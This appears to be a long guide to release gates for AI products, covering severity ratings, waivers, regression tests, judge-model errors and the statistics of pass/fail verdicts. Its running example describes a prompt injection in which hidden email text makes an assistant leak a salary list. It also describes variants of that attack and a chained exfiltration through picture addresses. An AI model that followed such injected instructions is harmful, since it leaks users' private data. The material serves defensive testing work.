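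OWASP's mitigation factor has a large effect because it multiplies the whole score. With strong protection, even the worst possible flaw scores 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so it can never be rated high. The approval step in the example also counts twice, as reduced autonomy and as protection. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak protection unless they can show otherwise, and it describes the 0.67 as provisional until organisations report how well their protections work. But its definition of partial protection includes measures that nobody has tested against a realistic attack, and in this example partial protection is enough to lower a blocking finding to medium. A team that uses the score in a gate would do better to apply its limit to the score before mitigation, or to have someone outside the team choose the factor.

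Published ratings of real flaws vary too. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a Copilot leak with a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while Rewterz, a security company, describes two other Copilot flaws from the same year as high severity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also answered three questions about the 9.3 flaw from SSVC, a method that uses a decision tree to reach an action instead of a number. CISA knew of no exploitation, did not think that attackers could automate the attack, and judged the technical impact to be total. OWASP is drafting a version of SSVC for AI agents, to be used alongside its own scores.

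### Harmful text and attacks that rarely work

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply encouraging a distressed colleague to harm himself. CVSS can't score this because nobody has broken into a system or tampered with any files. Microsoft accepts reports of such content from its finished products, but it decides only whether each report is in scope for investigation and gives no severity rating. It considers how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available and how the user was interacting with the system.

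This leaves a gap in the release gate, because a rule about critical and high findings doesn't apply to a finding without a rating. The rule also misses ordinary mistakes. An assistant that omits the deadline from its summary of a contract may cost a customer a lot of money, but the mistake isn't a security flaw because there is no attacker. Sullivan's rule deliberately excluded bugs with no security effect and left them to the usual bug process. A product team that adopts the rule for an AI system therefore has to write its own severity table for harmful content and wrong answers, with examples, before testing starts.

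Attacks that work only occasionally are also hard to rate. Microsoft says it considers ease of exploitation, but neither its AI table nor OWASP's formula includes a success rate. In OWASP's formula, unpredictability raises the score, so all else being equal, an assistant that fails against an attack occasionally can score higher than one that fails every time.

If an attack works on average once in fifty tries, and each try is independent, someone who sends fifty emails has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). But a report of the attack may never become a finding, because the attack is hard to reproduce. Microsoft's reward programme for AI flaws requires a vulnerability to be reproducible on the latest version, and an engineer who tries this attack ten times has an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time.

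A sensible approach is to rate the finding by what happens when the attack succeeds and to record the attack's success rate next to the rating. The team can then judge how reassuring a low success rate is. It offers very little reassurance for an attack by email, but more if each attempt costs the attacker money or alerts the company.

### Severity is different from capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous abilities in its models, also uses "High" and "Critical", but to describe what a model can do. Broadly, a model has High capability if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and Critical capability if it could create new ones.

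A model that is very good at breaking into computers could have High capability in cybersecurity with no open findings. The salary-list finding would be critical on Microsoft's scale even if the model inside the email assistant had no dangerous abilities. The product team can close that finding by repairing the assistant, but a developer usually keeps a capable model's abilities and adds safeguards or limits who can use it.

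The two grades affect each other when someone bypasses a safeguard. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer forbidden questions about weapons matters far more if the model can provide information that is hard to find elsewhere. The same jailbreak may therefore deserve a higher severity on a newer model, even if it works no more often. Teams that track both grades should keep them in separate fields, because "one High" in a release summary could refer to either.

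### Four meanings of "fixed"

Under Microsoft's 2010 guide, a product passes its final security review when the team has "fixed or mitigated" every issue found in the review. That phrase covers several quite different outcomes.

| What the team has done | In the email assistant | How the failure could return |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the cause | The model never treats text in an email as an instruction | A later update changes the model |
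| Blocked the attack | A filter deletes invisible text | The attacker uses visible text or a screenshot |
| Disabled the feature | The assistant can no longer send mail | Customers complain and someone switches it back on |
| Reduced the success rate | Training lowers it from 40% to 1% | The attacker sends more emails |

Removing the cause is best, but nobody yet has a dependable way to do that for prompt injection. The product team can get fairly close by changing the software around the model. For example, it could let the assistant send mail only to addresses the user has typed. The model might still follow the injected instructions, but the stranger could no longer choose where the salary list goes.

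OWASP gives similar advice for flaws that are serious only because of what the agent can do. In one of its examples, a flaw's CVSS score rises from 2.1 to 7.1 once the assessor accounts for the agent's abilities. OWASP says that repairing the flaw itself would barely help and that the team should instead limit the agent's freedom, tools or memory.

If the team has only added a filter, it should probably close the report of that email and keep the underlying weakness open as a separate finding.

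Disabling a feature is a complete fix for as long as the feature stays off. The regression test then has to check that it is off, including for customers whose administrators can change permissions.

For harmful answers, the only available fix is often to limit the success rate. None of the three Claude models in Franco's study avoided harmful answers entirely, so a gate that required zero would have blocked them all. A low success rate protects the salary list much less, because an attacker needs only one success. At a 1% rate, an attacker who sends 300 emails has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, again assuming independent tries. The team should set the limit and the number of trials before the retest, for the same reason that it sets the bug bar early.

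The finding's record should state which kind of fix the team used. Otherwise, someone who reads "fixed" a year later may remove a filter without knowing that it is the only thing blocking the attack.

### Who decides that a fix works

The engineer who wrote a fix is badly placed to test it, because she knows which wording she blocked and will naturally try that wording again. Someone new to the finding is more likely to move the instruction into an attachment or translate it into French.

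Microsoft's process has separated developers from reviewers from the start. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* requires a team independent of the developers to carry out the final security review. Under the 2010 guide, the security adviser must be able to report a failed requirement without interference from the project team. The tracking software also enforces the separation by letting developers upload evidence but reserving some functions for testers, advisers and security leads. For Microsoft's online services, *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* adds that both a security manager and a privacy manager verify each task before release.

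A company with six employees cannot do all this, but it can ask a colleague who didn't write the fix to run the retest, and it can keep the finding open until that person signs it off. Microsoft also allows an outside expert to act as the adviser, though it prefers an internal group that knows the organisation.

### Medium findings that add up

A gate that looks at findings one at a time can miss a serious problem made of smaller ones. Suppose that the email assistant has three open findings, all medium:

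- A hidden instruction can change the wording of a summary.
- The assistant searches all of a user's files when it needs only the inbox.
- The summary window loads pictures from any web address.

A stranger could exploit all three findings with one email. Its hidden instruction tells the assistant to look up the salary list and put the figures into the web address of a picture. When the window tries to load the picture, it sends the figures to the stranger's server. The combined attack is critical on Microsoft's scale because the user doesn't have to click anything, although none of the findings would have blocked the release on its own.

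If a flaw combines with something Windows does by design to produce a worse kind of flaw, Microsoft gives it the worse rating in its Windows classification. A product team can extend this rule to several flaws by recording the whole chain as a separate finding with its own severity. Fixing any link breaks the chain, and the easiest fix is probably to stop the window from loading outside pictures. The other two findings stay open, and the team has to review them again when it adds a feature that could replace the missing link.

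The security reviewer should read the open medium findings together before each release to spot any that could be chained. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software because, as OWASP points out, an agent can connect several weaknesses by itself while pursuing a goal.

### Waivers

Companies sometimes decide to release with a blocking finding still open. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* treats this as normal. It repeats that nobody should relax the bug bar, but it also says that expecting full compliance at all times is unreasonable. Raising a standard can itself put teams in breach of it, since they need time to catch up. Similarly, when an AI team adds a newly published attack to its test suite, the version already in use may fail along with the candidate.

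Microsoft allows temporary exceptions, a form of waiver. The team records why it needs the exception, how it will reduce the risk in the meantime, how it will fix the problem and when the exception expires. The severity determines how senior the approving manager must be. If the exception expires before the problem is fixed, the team must apply again. The manager must also review the exception if the risk changes.

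For the email assistant, a waiver might name the head of product as the person who accepts the risk until 15 December. Until then, the assistant would send mail only within the company, while a named engineer builds the approval step. The waiver should also state what happens if the engineer is late. It could require the team to switch off outgoing mail until somebody makes a new decision, since customers will already be using the new version and it will be too late to block the release.

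Expiry dates do not help much if managers renew waivers automatically. A team can guard against this by sending each renewal to someone more senior than the person who approved the last one.

### Should the rule have exceptions?

The main argument for an absolute rule is that it resists deadline pressure. Sullivan notes that developers judging an ordinary bug reasonably consider how close the release is and how much code they would have to retest. Neither matters to an attacker, who will exploit a security flaw whether the team found it a year or a week before release. A manager deciding on an exception also feels the effects of a delay immediately, while the harm from a leak is uncertain and falls largely on customers. If nobody can grant an exception, there is no point in asking for one, and developers have a reason to fix serious flaws early.

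Critics can reply that people will find reasons to rate a finding medium when a high rating means a missed launch. Sullivan's table makes this harder because staff cannot lower the severity it produces. But they still choose the description that goes into it, and the right description of an AI finding is often debatable. In the salary-list example, the rating could depend on whether a request for a summary counted as interaction, or whether an approval button was strong protection. Requiring an independent reviewer to approve every downgrade, with a written reason, would at least leave a record.

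Lipner (2018), in *(Managing) risky business*, rejects an absolute rule. He was writing as executive director of SAFECode, an industry group for software security. He defines risk as threat times vulnerability times consequences, and says nobody can measure any of the three well. Perfect security would cost an infinite amount, so companies have to rely on judgement. He would use the bug bar to inform a meeting between a product manager and a security manager of equal rank. The security manager makes sure the product manager understands the risk, and the product manager decides whether to accept it.

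Lipner says that in his experience this leads to sound decisions without conflict, but he offers no data. His arrangement also gives the final word to the person with the deadline. Under Microsoft's 2010 guide, by contrast, if the security adviser and the product team cannot agree on a compromise, the adviser cannot approve the release, and the team must either meet the requirements or take the matter to senior executives. The company says never to relax the bar, and this process leaves it unchanged, but a product can still ship below it if an identifiable person allows the exception.

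An absolute rule can also keep a better version from users. If a candidate fixes two critical findings in the baseline but reopens a high-severity one, blocking it leaves users with the two critical flaws. With ordinary software, the team would usually release the two fixes without the change that caused the regression, and this also works for changes to an AI system's filters or instructions. It often fails when the change is a new model, because the improvements and the regression come in the same set of weights. The team may be able to turn off the affected feature and release the rest. If it can't, a temporary waiver seems better than leaving the worse version in place, provided the team has confirmed that both critical findings are fixed and isn't just hoping that the new model is safer overall.

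Any rule about known findings also makes the gate harder to pass for a team that does a lot of red teaming, because that team will have more findings to fix than one that does very little. The remedy is to make a minimum amount of testing part of the gate, and to have someone other than the product team set that minimum.

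## How is a finding turned into a test, and when is the test run?

Suppose the product team has fixed the salary-list attack by requiring the user's approval before anything goes to an outside address. To stop a later change from undoing the fix, the team needs a test that repeats the attack and automatically detects whether it succeeds.

### Recording the failure

Saving the stranger's message is not enough, because the attack also depended on the assistant's instructions, the files it could search and the model it used. If the test account contains no salary list, for example, the assistant has nothing to leak, and the test will pass even on an unprotected version.

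| What to record | In the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Input | The stranger's message, including its invisible text, and the user's request for a summary |
| Instructions | The full standing text, with its version number |
| Documents | A test mailbox and a folder with a fake salary list |
| Tools and permissions | File search and outgoing mail, set as they were when the attack worked |
| Model | The exact dated version |
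| Sampling settings | Mainly the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each word |
| Forbidden result | Salary data leaving the company without the user's approval |

Zhou suggests filling test documents with invented names and record numbers in realistic formats. If every salary on a fake list is an unusual number, a simple text search can find those numbers in an outgoing message, even if the assistant has rewritten the list as a paragraph.

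*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that automates much of the recording. It saves the input and output whenever an agent calls the model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can then rerun the incident, taking some steps from the recording and running others live with new code. One of the paper's six incidents was an email sent to too many people, which Chawla and Koul fixed with a list of permitted recipients. Their test replays the model's original decision to send the email and runs the email tool live. In all six incidents, the test failed on the unprotected code and passed on both the repaired code and harmless edits. When they also replayed the tool's output, every test failed even on the repaired code, because the recording always returned the old unsafe result.

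Replayed tests are fast and give the same result every time. But Chawla and Koul used simulated models and wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so six successes out of six are weak evidence of how many faults the method would catch elsewhere. Replaying a decision also can't show whether a new model would make it. The product team therefore needs two versions of its test. One replays the decision to send the list and checks that the approval step stops it. The other runs the model live and checks whether it still tries to send the list.

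### Writing the pass condition

"The assistant behaves safely" is too vague for a computer to check. A better condition is that no message goes to an outside address without the user's approval, and that the summary covers the genuine emails. The second requirement is needed because an assistant that crashes would meet the first by sending nothing.

The team also has to decide how to record a test in which the model tries to send the salary list and the approval step blocks it. The product has passed, since nothing leaked, but the team should record the attempt separately. If attempts rise from 5% to 50% after a model update, protecting the list depends almost entirely on users reading the approval message carefully.

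### Confirming that the test can fail

The team next runs the test on the unfixed version, where it should fail. The attack works only 40% of the time, so a single run would probably miss it, and the team has to repeat the test. The team then does the same on the fixed version, where the test should pass.

Somebody has to read each test's pass condition and decide whether it describes what the product should do, especially when a language model wrote the test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted faults into past code changes, had language models write tests for those changes, and accepted the tests without checking them. Some tests required the faulty behaviour, because the models wrote them as if each change was what the developer wanted. Such tests can build up in a suite and make the faults harder to fix. Running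 them on the old and new versions does not solve this problem, because a test written from a faulty change will pass on that change.

A team can also deliberately damage the fix to see whether the test fails. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to their repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Their tests caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. Another 110 did not affect how the tools handled the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them. A recording tests only one input, so the team needs variants to test others.

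### Variants and harmless look-alikes

The suite should include the variations on the salary-list attack mentioned earlier, such as a screenshot or a French translation, as well as a request for a different document. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to see what the fix failed to cover.

The suite also needs harmless cases that resemble the attack, to catch a fix that blocks too much:

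- A newsletter contains invisible preview text, as marketing emails often do. The assistant should summarise it normally.
- A colleague writes, "Please forward this to Maria." The summary should mention the request, and the assistant should not act on it.
- The user asks the assistant to send the salary list to the company's outside accountant. It should ask for approval and then send it.

### Four ways to judge a result

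| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the action or the state of the system | The outgoing mail log contains no message to an outside address | Misses harm done only in words |
| Match a rule | No outgoing text contains a salary from the fake list | Misses "just under 90,000" |
| Use a judge model | The summary is accurate and complete | Makes mistakes, some of them systematic |
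| Ask a person | A reply to a distressed colleague is safe and kind | Slow and expensive, and people disagree |

When an agent's action is enough to show whether it passed a test, the team should check the action. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that this also makes it easier to test in several languages, since the record of the agent's actions does not depend on how the agent words its replies.

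Checks on actions and checks on text catch different failures. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, a judge model reviewed 60 answers that automatic checks had already graded. It accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the checks had rejected. These 13 read well, but the checks had rejected them for being slow or coming through the wrong part of the system. The judge also rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the checks had accepted, for faults such as inventing product features or breaking off in the middle.

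### How often are judge models wrong?

To check a judge model, the team takes a sample of outputs and has two people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include plenty of real failures. If 90 of 100 outputs are safe, a judge that calls everything safe will agree with people 90% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

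Here, the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. Even the two human reviewers, who agreed on 83% of the 60 answers, had a kappa of only 0.36.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judge models with human labels on general quality and correctness. On one popular set of questions, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if the three verdicts were equally common. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and the kappa figure probably includes them. A better reason for caution is that Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on that set and the second-lowest on a harder one, so a team has to check its judge on its own cases.

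In a release gate, a false alarm delays a good version, while a miss lets a bad one through. Three papers compared judge models with human safety labels in enough detail to separate the two kinds of error: *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), on assistants with long-term memory; *SARSteer* (2025), on models that accept speech; and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), on attacks that vary the language and tense of a request.

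| | False alarms among safe answers | Misses among unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 112 of 678 (17%) | 2 of 177 (1%) |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 10 of about 75 (13%) | 26 of about 195 (13%) |

The approximate totals in the last row follow from the paper's published percentages. The paper's 9.6% miss rate is a share of all answers, including the safe ones.

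In all 43 false alarms in *SARSteer*, the model refused a harmful request and then explained the danger or offered a legitimate alternative, but the judge flagged the response because of its topic. A judge could make the same mistake with the email assistant by failing what is probably the best possible answer, a summary that says, "This message contains a hidden instruction to forward your salary list, which I ignored."

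By contrast, three judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, missed more violations than they wrongly reported. One of them, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every one it wrongly reported, or about five when the prompt included worked examples. Another judge's safety filter often stopped it from grading the bad answers.

The best recent figures come from *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), where the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, received a description of the unsafe answer to look for. It agreed with people on 95% to 96% of 100 examples, but it gave no verdict on 5% of the 6,920 answers, and the researchers counted these as not matching the unsafe answer. A release gate should send answers without a verdict to a person, because a judge may be most likely to refuse to grade the worst outputs.

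*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst figures. Four older safety judges did little better than guessing on 2,746 outputs from attacks, half of which were harmful. An ordinary test suite should produce fewer errors, because the researchers labelled only outputs that another judge had already called harmful, which removed most of the easy safe cases. Judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so taking a vote does not reliably correct their errors.

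Judge errors can change the verdict on a release. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge called 34% of answers unsafe and the human annotator 21%. A gate with a limit of 25% would block that version on the judge's count and pass it on the human one. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

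*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more complex correction that lets error rates differ between kinds of output. Both corrections help with totals, but neither shows which individual verdicts are wrong. For the salary list, where even one leak is serious, a person should read every output that the judge flags.

### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge can raise or lower a score even if every answer stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave fixed answers to eight judge models. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size raised accuracy on one difficult set from 46% to 62%, but moving between successive MiniMax releases made no reliable difference. A team therefore can't tell how much a newer judge's grading will differ from the old one's without checking.

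Suppose the old judge failed 8 of the baseline's 200 answers and the new judge fails 14 of the candidate's. The candidate may be worse, or the new judge may be stricter. To find out, the team has to regrade the baseline's answers with the new judge, so it needs to have kept them. It should also keep the judge's version, prompt, settings and raw replies. Yang and colleagues ran an experiment with debating judges in which their software counted any first-round reply it could not read as a vote for answer A. They had not saved the raw replies, so they could not say how often this had happened.

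If a gate shows the judge two answers side by side, the team should also run each comparison a second time with the order reversed. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on every run, yet chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

### What else belongs in the suite

Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, warn developers against relying on broad benchmarks, where a combined score moves by a few points and nobody knows why. They recommend tests of specific expected behaviours. For the email assistant, these might include:

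| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Past failures | The salary-list attack and its variants |
| Core tasks | A summary of a contract includes the deadline |
| Policy cases | The assistant refuses to search a colleague's medical records |
| Over-refusal | A payroll manager can still open the salary list |
| Fairness | Two customers with different names get equally full replies |

New test cases drawn from everyday use tend to be ordinary requests. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes sorting cases into four groups (ordinary tasks, complex tasks, prompts that tempt the system to invent facts, and attacks) so that the ordinary ones don't crowd out the rest.

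### Keeping the suite useful

Each case should have a version number and a link to the finding behind it. Changing a pass condition creates a new test, which the team should also run on the baseline. Adding cases can lower the pass rate even when nothing has become worse. If the baseline passes 98 of 100 cases, and the candidate passes the same 98 plus 12 of 20 difficult new ones, the pass rate falls from 98% to 92%. The team should therefore compare the two versions only on cases that both have run.

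A team can retire a test case when the feature it tests no longer exists or its pass condition turns out to be wrong. Passing for two years is a poor reason to delete a security test, though the team could run it less often. Someone other than the developer whose work the test is blocking should approve its removal.

The team should also hide some variants from developers and tell them only the type of attack and the pass rate. Otherwise a fix may cover only the stored wording, and a model trained on the stored cases may pass them without becoming safer. Once a developer has seen a hidden case to fix a problem, the team has to replace that case.

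Stored attacks need restricted access because they may still work on customers' older versions or on other companies' products. Recordings can also contain passwords and personal data, which Chawla and Koul's tool removes before saving. A coding assistant that reads the test folder could also follow the instructions in the stored attacks. The team should keep attacks in separate storage, limit who can open them, and run the tests with a mail server that has no outside connection.

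### Which changes trigger which tests

Zhou's framework for regulated software starts with six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security failures, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. The team writes tests for each risk and puts the most valuable ones, along with past failures, into a small frozen suite. The suite runs automatically when the model, the prompt templates, the document retrieval method or a large part of the document collection changes. It compares results with the baseline and checks for broken requirements, so a differently worded answer can still pass.

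Bigger changes require more testing. Applied to the email assistant, the schedule might look like this:

| Event | Tests |
|---|---|
| Any edit to code or instructions | Replayed tests, plus a small live set that includes every past critical or high finding |
| Before merging an edit into the main version | The full suite with the live model |
| New model, tool or permission | The full suite and new red teaming |
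| Before release | The full suite several times, with people reading the flagged outputs |
| After release | Selected tests on a schedule |

Zhou would allow running only part of the suite for a minor prompt change. This is a reasonable way to save time, but that part should always include the tests for the worst past failures, because an edit that looks minor can undo a critical fix.

Running every test before each merge is often practical. The application in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* took about 13 minutes to run 133 tests, and each extra test added around six seconds. For larger suites, *CASPER* (2026) proposes grouping similar cases, using logs of the agent's behaviour to predict which groups a change has most likely broken, and running those first. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that works for every model update, so it is safer to use such predictions to order the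 tests than to skip any.

Zhou's design is a useful list of what to set up, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. It gives no numerical limits, and Zhou says nobody has evaluated it across several organisations. The paper announces a case study of an assistant for clinical research but includes only short examples from it.

### Releasing in stages and going back

Even a large test suite will lack some requests that real users make. Zhou suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives real requests and the team records its outputs without acting on them. The new version of the email assistant could write summaries that nobody sees, with outgoing mail switched off. This would reveal unfamiliar kinds of request, but not whether users approve outgoing messages without reading them.

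The team can learn that from a limited rollout to, say, 1% of customers. It should write down beforehand what would stop the rollout, such as one confirmed leak or a doubling of complaints about missing information.

To roll back a release, the team has to restore the old model, instructions, filters and permissions together, because old instructions combined with a new model make a version that nobody has tested. Rolling back also brings back any flaw the new version had fixed, and it can't recall emails already sent. A separate switch for outgoing mail is therefore worth having, since the team can turn it off within minutes and leave everything else running.

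### When the provider can change the model

The product team should stay on a dated version of its rented model where it can, a practice often called pinning. However, Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, and that both the weights and the software that runs them can change without a new version number.

Even if the team has changed nothing, it should rerun the tests regularly, for example a small set every night and the full suite every week. If a test newly fails, the team should repeat it before blaming the provider.

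A rented judge model can change in the same way. To detect this, the team can have the judge grade a fixed set of old, human-labeled outputs on each scheduled run. If its verdicts on those outputs shift, the judge has probably changed. If they stay the same while the assistant's pass rate falls, the problem is more likely to be in the assistant or its model.

The team should test the replacement for a pinned version well before the provider retires the old one, because after that it will have no baseline to return to.

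## How does a gate reach a verdict when the same test can pass and fail?

A gate can mistakenly release a regression or block a version that has nothing wrong with it. A gate that runs each test once and requires every test to pass will often make both mistakes.

Suppose a change makes the email assistant leak the salary list in 10% of runs. A single run will miss the problem 90% of the time. If the team runs the test 29 times, the chance of seeing no leak falls to about 5% (0.9^29).

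Suppose the candidate is good and each of the suite's 200 tests passes 99% of the time. The occasional failure comes from a clumsy summary or a mistake by the judge model. All 200 tests pass together only 13% of the time (0.99^200), so the gate will block this good candidate about seven times out of eight.

Rerunning a failed test and ignoring the failure if the second run passes is reasonable for a test of summary quality, but for a security test it discards the evidence the team was looking for. With this rule, the gate blocks the sound version only about 2% of the time. But the salary-list attack, which worked in 40% of runs before the fix, has to succeed twice in a row to block a release, and that happens only 16% of the time.

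### What zero failures prove

If an attack succeeds at a given rate, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − rate)^n. The team can use this to work out how many clean runs it needs to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If an attack succeeded at least 1% of the time, 299 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. After that many clean runs, the team can be fairly confident that the attack's success rate is below 1%. The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the rate to be ruled out, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs.

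This result applies only to the inputs that the team tested. If all 299 runs used the original email, they show very little about a French translation of it. Using 299 different emails doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the team has 1,000 variants of the attack, only one of which works, and that one works every time. If the team tests 299 variants chosen at random, it has a 70% chance of missing the one that works. The average success rate across the 1,000 variants is below 1%, but an attacker who finds the working variant will send that one.

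The runs also have to be independent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on regression tests for agents, points out that some providers store a model's answers and return them when the same input is repeated. A team that receives 299 copies of one stored answer has in effect done one run.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

In most tests of ordinary work, the candidate doesn't have to pass every run. The product team might require the assistant to include the deadline at least 85% of the time when it summarizes a contract. If the candidate does so in 45 runs out of 50, its observed pass rate is 90%, but its true rate could be lower than 85%.

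The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 100%. For 50 passes out of 50, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the assistant never fails. Wilson's formula gives 92.9% to 100%.

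Bhardwaj uses the interval to reach one of three verdicts. A test passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict with a limit of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 37 of 50 | 60.4% to 84.1% | Fail |
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
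| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Bhardwaj prints slightly different intervals for the last three results, but the verdicts are the same.

Giving the third verdict is more honest than forcing a decision, but teams will see it often. With 50 runs, a test needs at least 48 passes to clear the 85% limit. An assistant with a true pass rate of 90% gets that many only about 11% of the time.

In Bhardwaj's gate, a failed test blocks the release. If no test fails but one is inconclusive, the whole suite is inconclusive and a person has to decide. With 200 tests of this kind, nearly every release would need that person's decision, and they would probably start approving releases by habit. A better gate would first rerun the inconclusive tests, up to a limit, and refer only those that remain unclear to a person.

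### Fixed limits and comparisons with the baseline

A fixed limit can pass a candidate that is worse than the version users already have. If the baseline includes the deadline 98% of the time, a candidate that includes it in 180 of 200 runs still passes the 85% limit, although it omits the deadline about five times as often.

A comparison with the baseline would catch that fall but can miss a slow decline. Suppose each release is two points worse than the one before, and the suite is too small to detect a two-point difference. After five releases the product is ten points worse, even though each release passed its comparison. A comparison also doesn't show whether the baseline was good enough. A gate therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

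In Bhardwaj's comparison, a candidate fails only if its pass rate has fallen by a statistically significant amount and by at least a minimum that the team chose in advance. It passes if there is no significant fall and the team did enough runs to have detected one. The second condition is important because ten runs will rarely reveal a significant fall, however bad the candidate is. Oddly, a fall that is statistically significant but smaller than the minimum counts as inconclusive, even though the team knows the pass rate fell.

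*AgentDevel* (2026) describes a gate that weighs the individual cases the candidate fixed against those it broke. The paper deliberately sets no universal limits, so each team has to set its own.

### Comparing the same cases

The team can learn much more from the same number of runs if it gives both versions the same cases and compares the results case by case.

Suppose the baseline passes 450 of 500 cases and the candidate passes 438, a fall from 90% to 87.6%. If the team treats these as two unrelated samples, the fall is weak evidence of a regression, because two equally good versions would produce a fall at least this large about 11% of the time.

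But suppose the team also knows that the candidate failed 16 cases the baseline had passed and passed four the baseline had failed. The other 480 cases had the same result on both versions, so they don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, the candidate would be as likely to pass as to fail each of the 20 cases where the results differed. The chance of it failing 16 or more of them would be 0.6%, so this result is strong evidence that the candidate is worse.

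This is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's 1947 test. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied it to compressed models and other changes meant to make models cheaper to run. They calculate that when accuracy is 50% and 10% of cases change, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. A team would need about five times as many cases to compensate.

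In one experiment, storing some of Llama 3.1's intermediate results less precisely lowered accuracy by 0.79 points across about 25,000 questions. Although the drop was small, a paired test put the chance of an equally good model doing so badly at about 1 in 60,000.

Kübler and colleagues also reran the unchanged model with the same command, always taking the most likely next word, and 1.3% of the questions still changed between right and wrong. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different word. Moving the model to other hardware or software changed up to 2.8% of the questions. Some of the flips Sheng and Lu counted may therefore also be noise, even though they too always took the most likely next word.

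The paired test gives every case equal weight, so it would show no evidence of a decline in the earlier 500-case example even if the salary-list attack was among the losses.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing test cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on about 12,000 questions and found that nearly half the results never changed. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. This method is useful for measuring average quality, but it would be a bad way to choose security tests because it would remove any attack that a good fix blocks every time.

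### Which cases have really changed?

McNemar's test shows whether the candidate is worse overall but not which cases got worse. A case with a true pass rate of 70% on both versions will pass on the baseline and fail on the candidate 21% of the time. The team has to run a case several times on each version to find out whether its pass rate has changed.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied a method that clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than the error in the questionnaire. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small models, ten times each, and treated each question like a patient. The method divides the change in a question's pass rate by an estimate of the random error in such changes. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the change counts as reliable.

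Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but 11% of the questions improved reliably and 10% got worse. Cacioli compared these results with a single run of each version in which the model always chose its most likely next word. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those had not changed reliably, and the runs missed 179 of the 425 questions that had.

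These figures show that one run is a poor guide to individual cases, but the method treats too much noise as real change. By Cacioli's error estimate, a difference of two correct answers in ten is reliable. Yet if both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores will differ by two or more about half the time. The estimate is too small for such questions because it averages over all 2,000, including 1,430 that Llama 3 got either always right or always wrong, which lowers the average. The paper also gives two conflicting totals for the Llama questions that changed, 426 and 591. For the other pair, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the number of questions with worse results was within the range Cacioli got by shuffling the version labels at random.

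A safer method is to test each case separately, for example with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference between two groups would be by chance. If a case passed ten out of ten runs on the baseline, it must fail at least four out of ten on the candidate for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Ten runs are therefore enough to find a case that has clearly broken, but not one that now fails occasionally.

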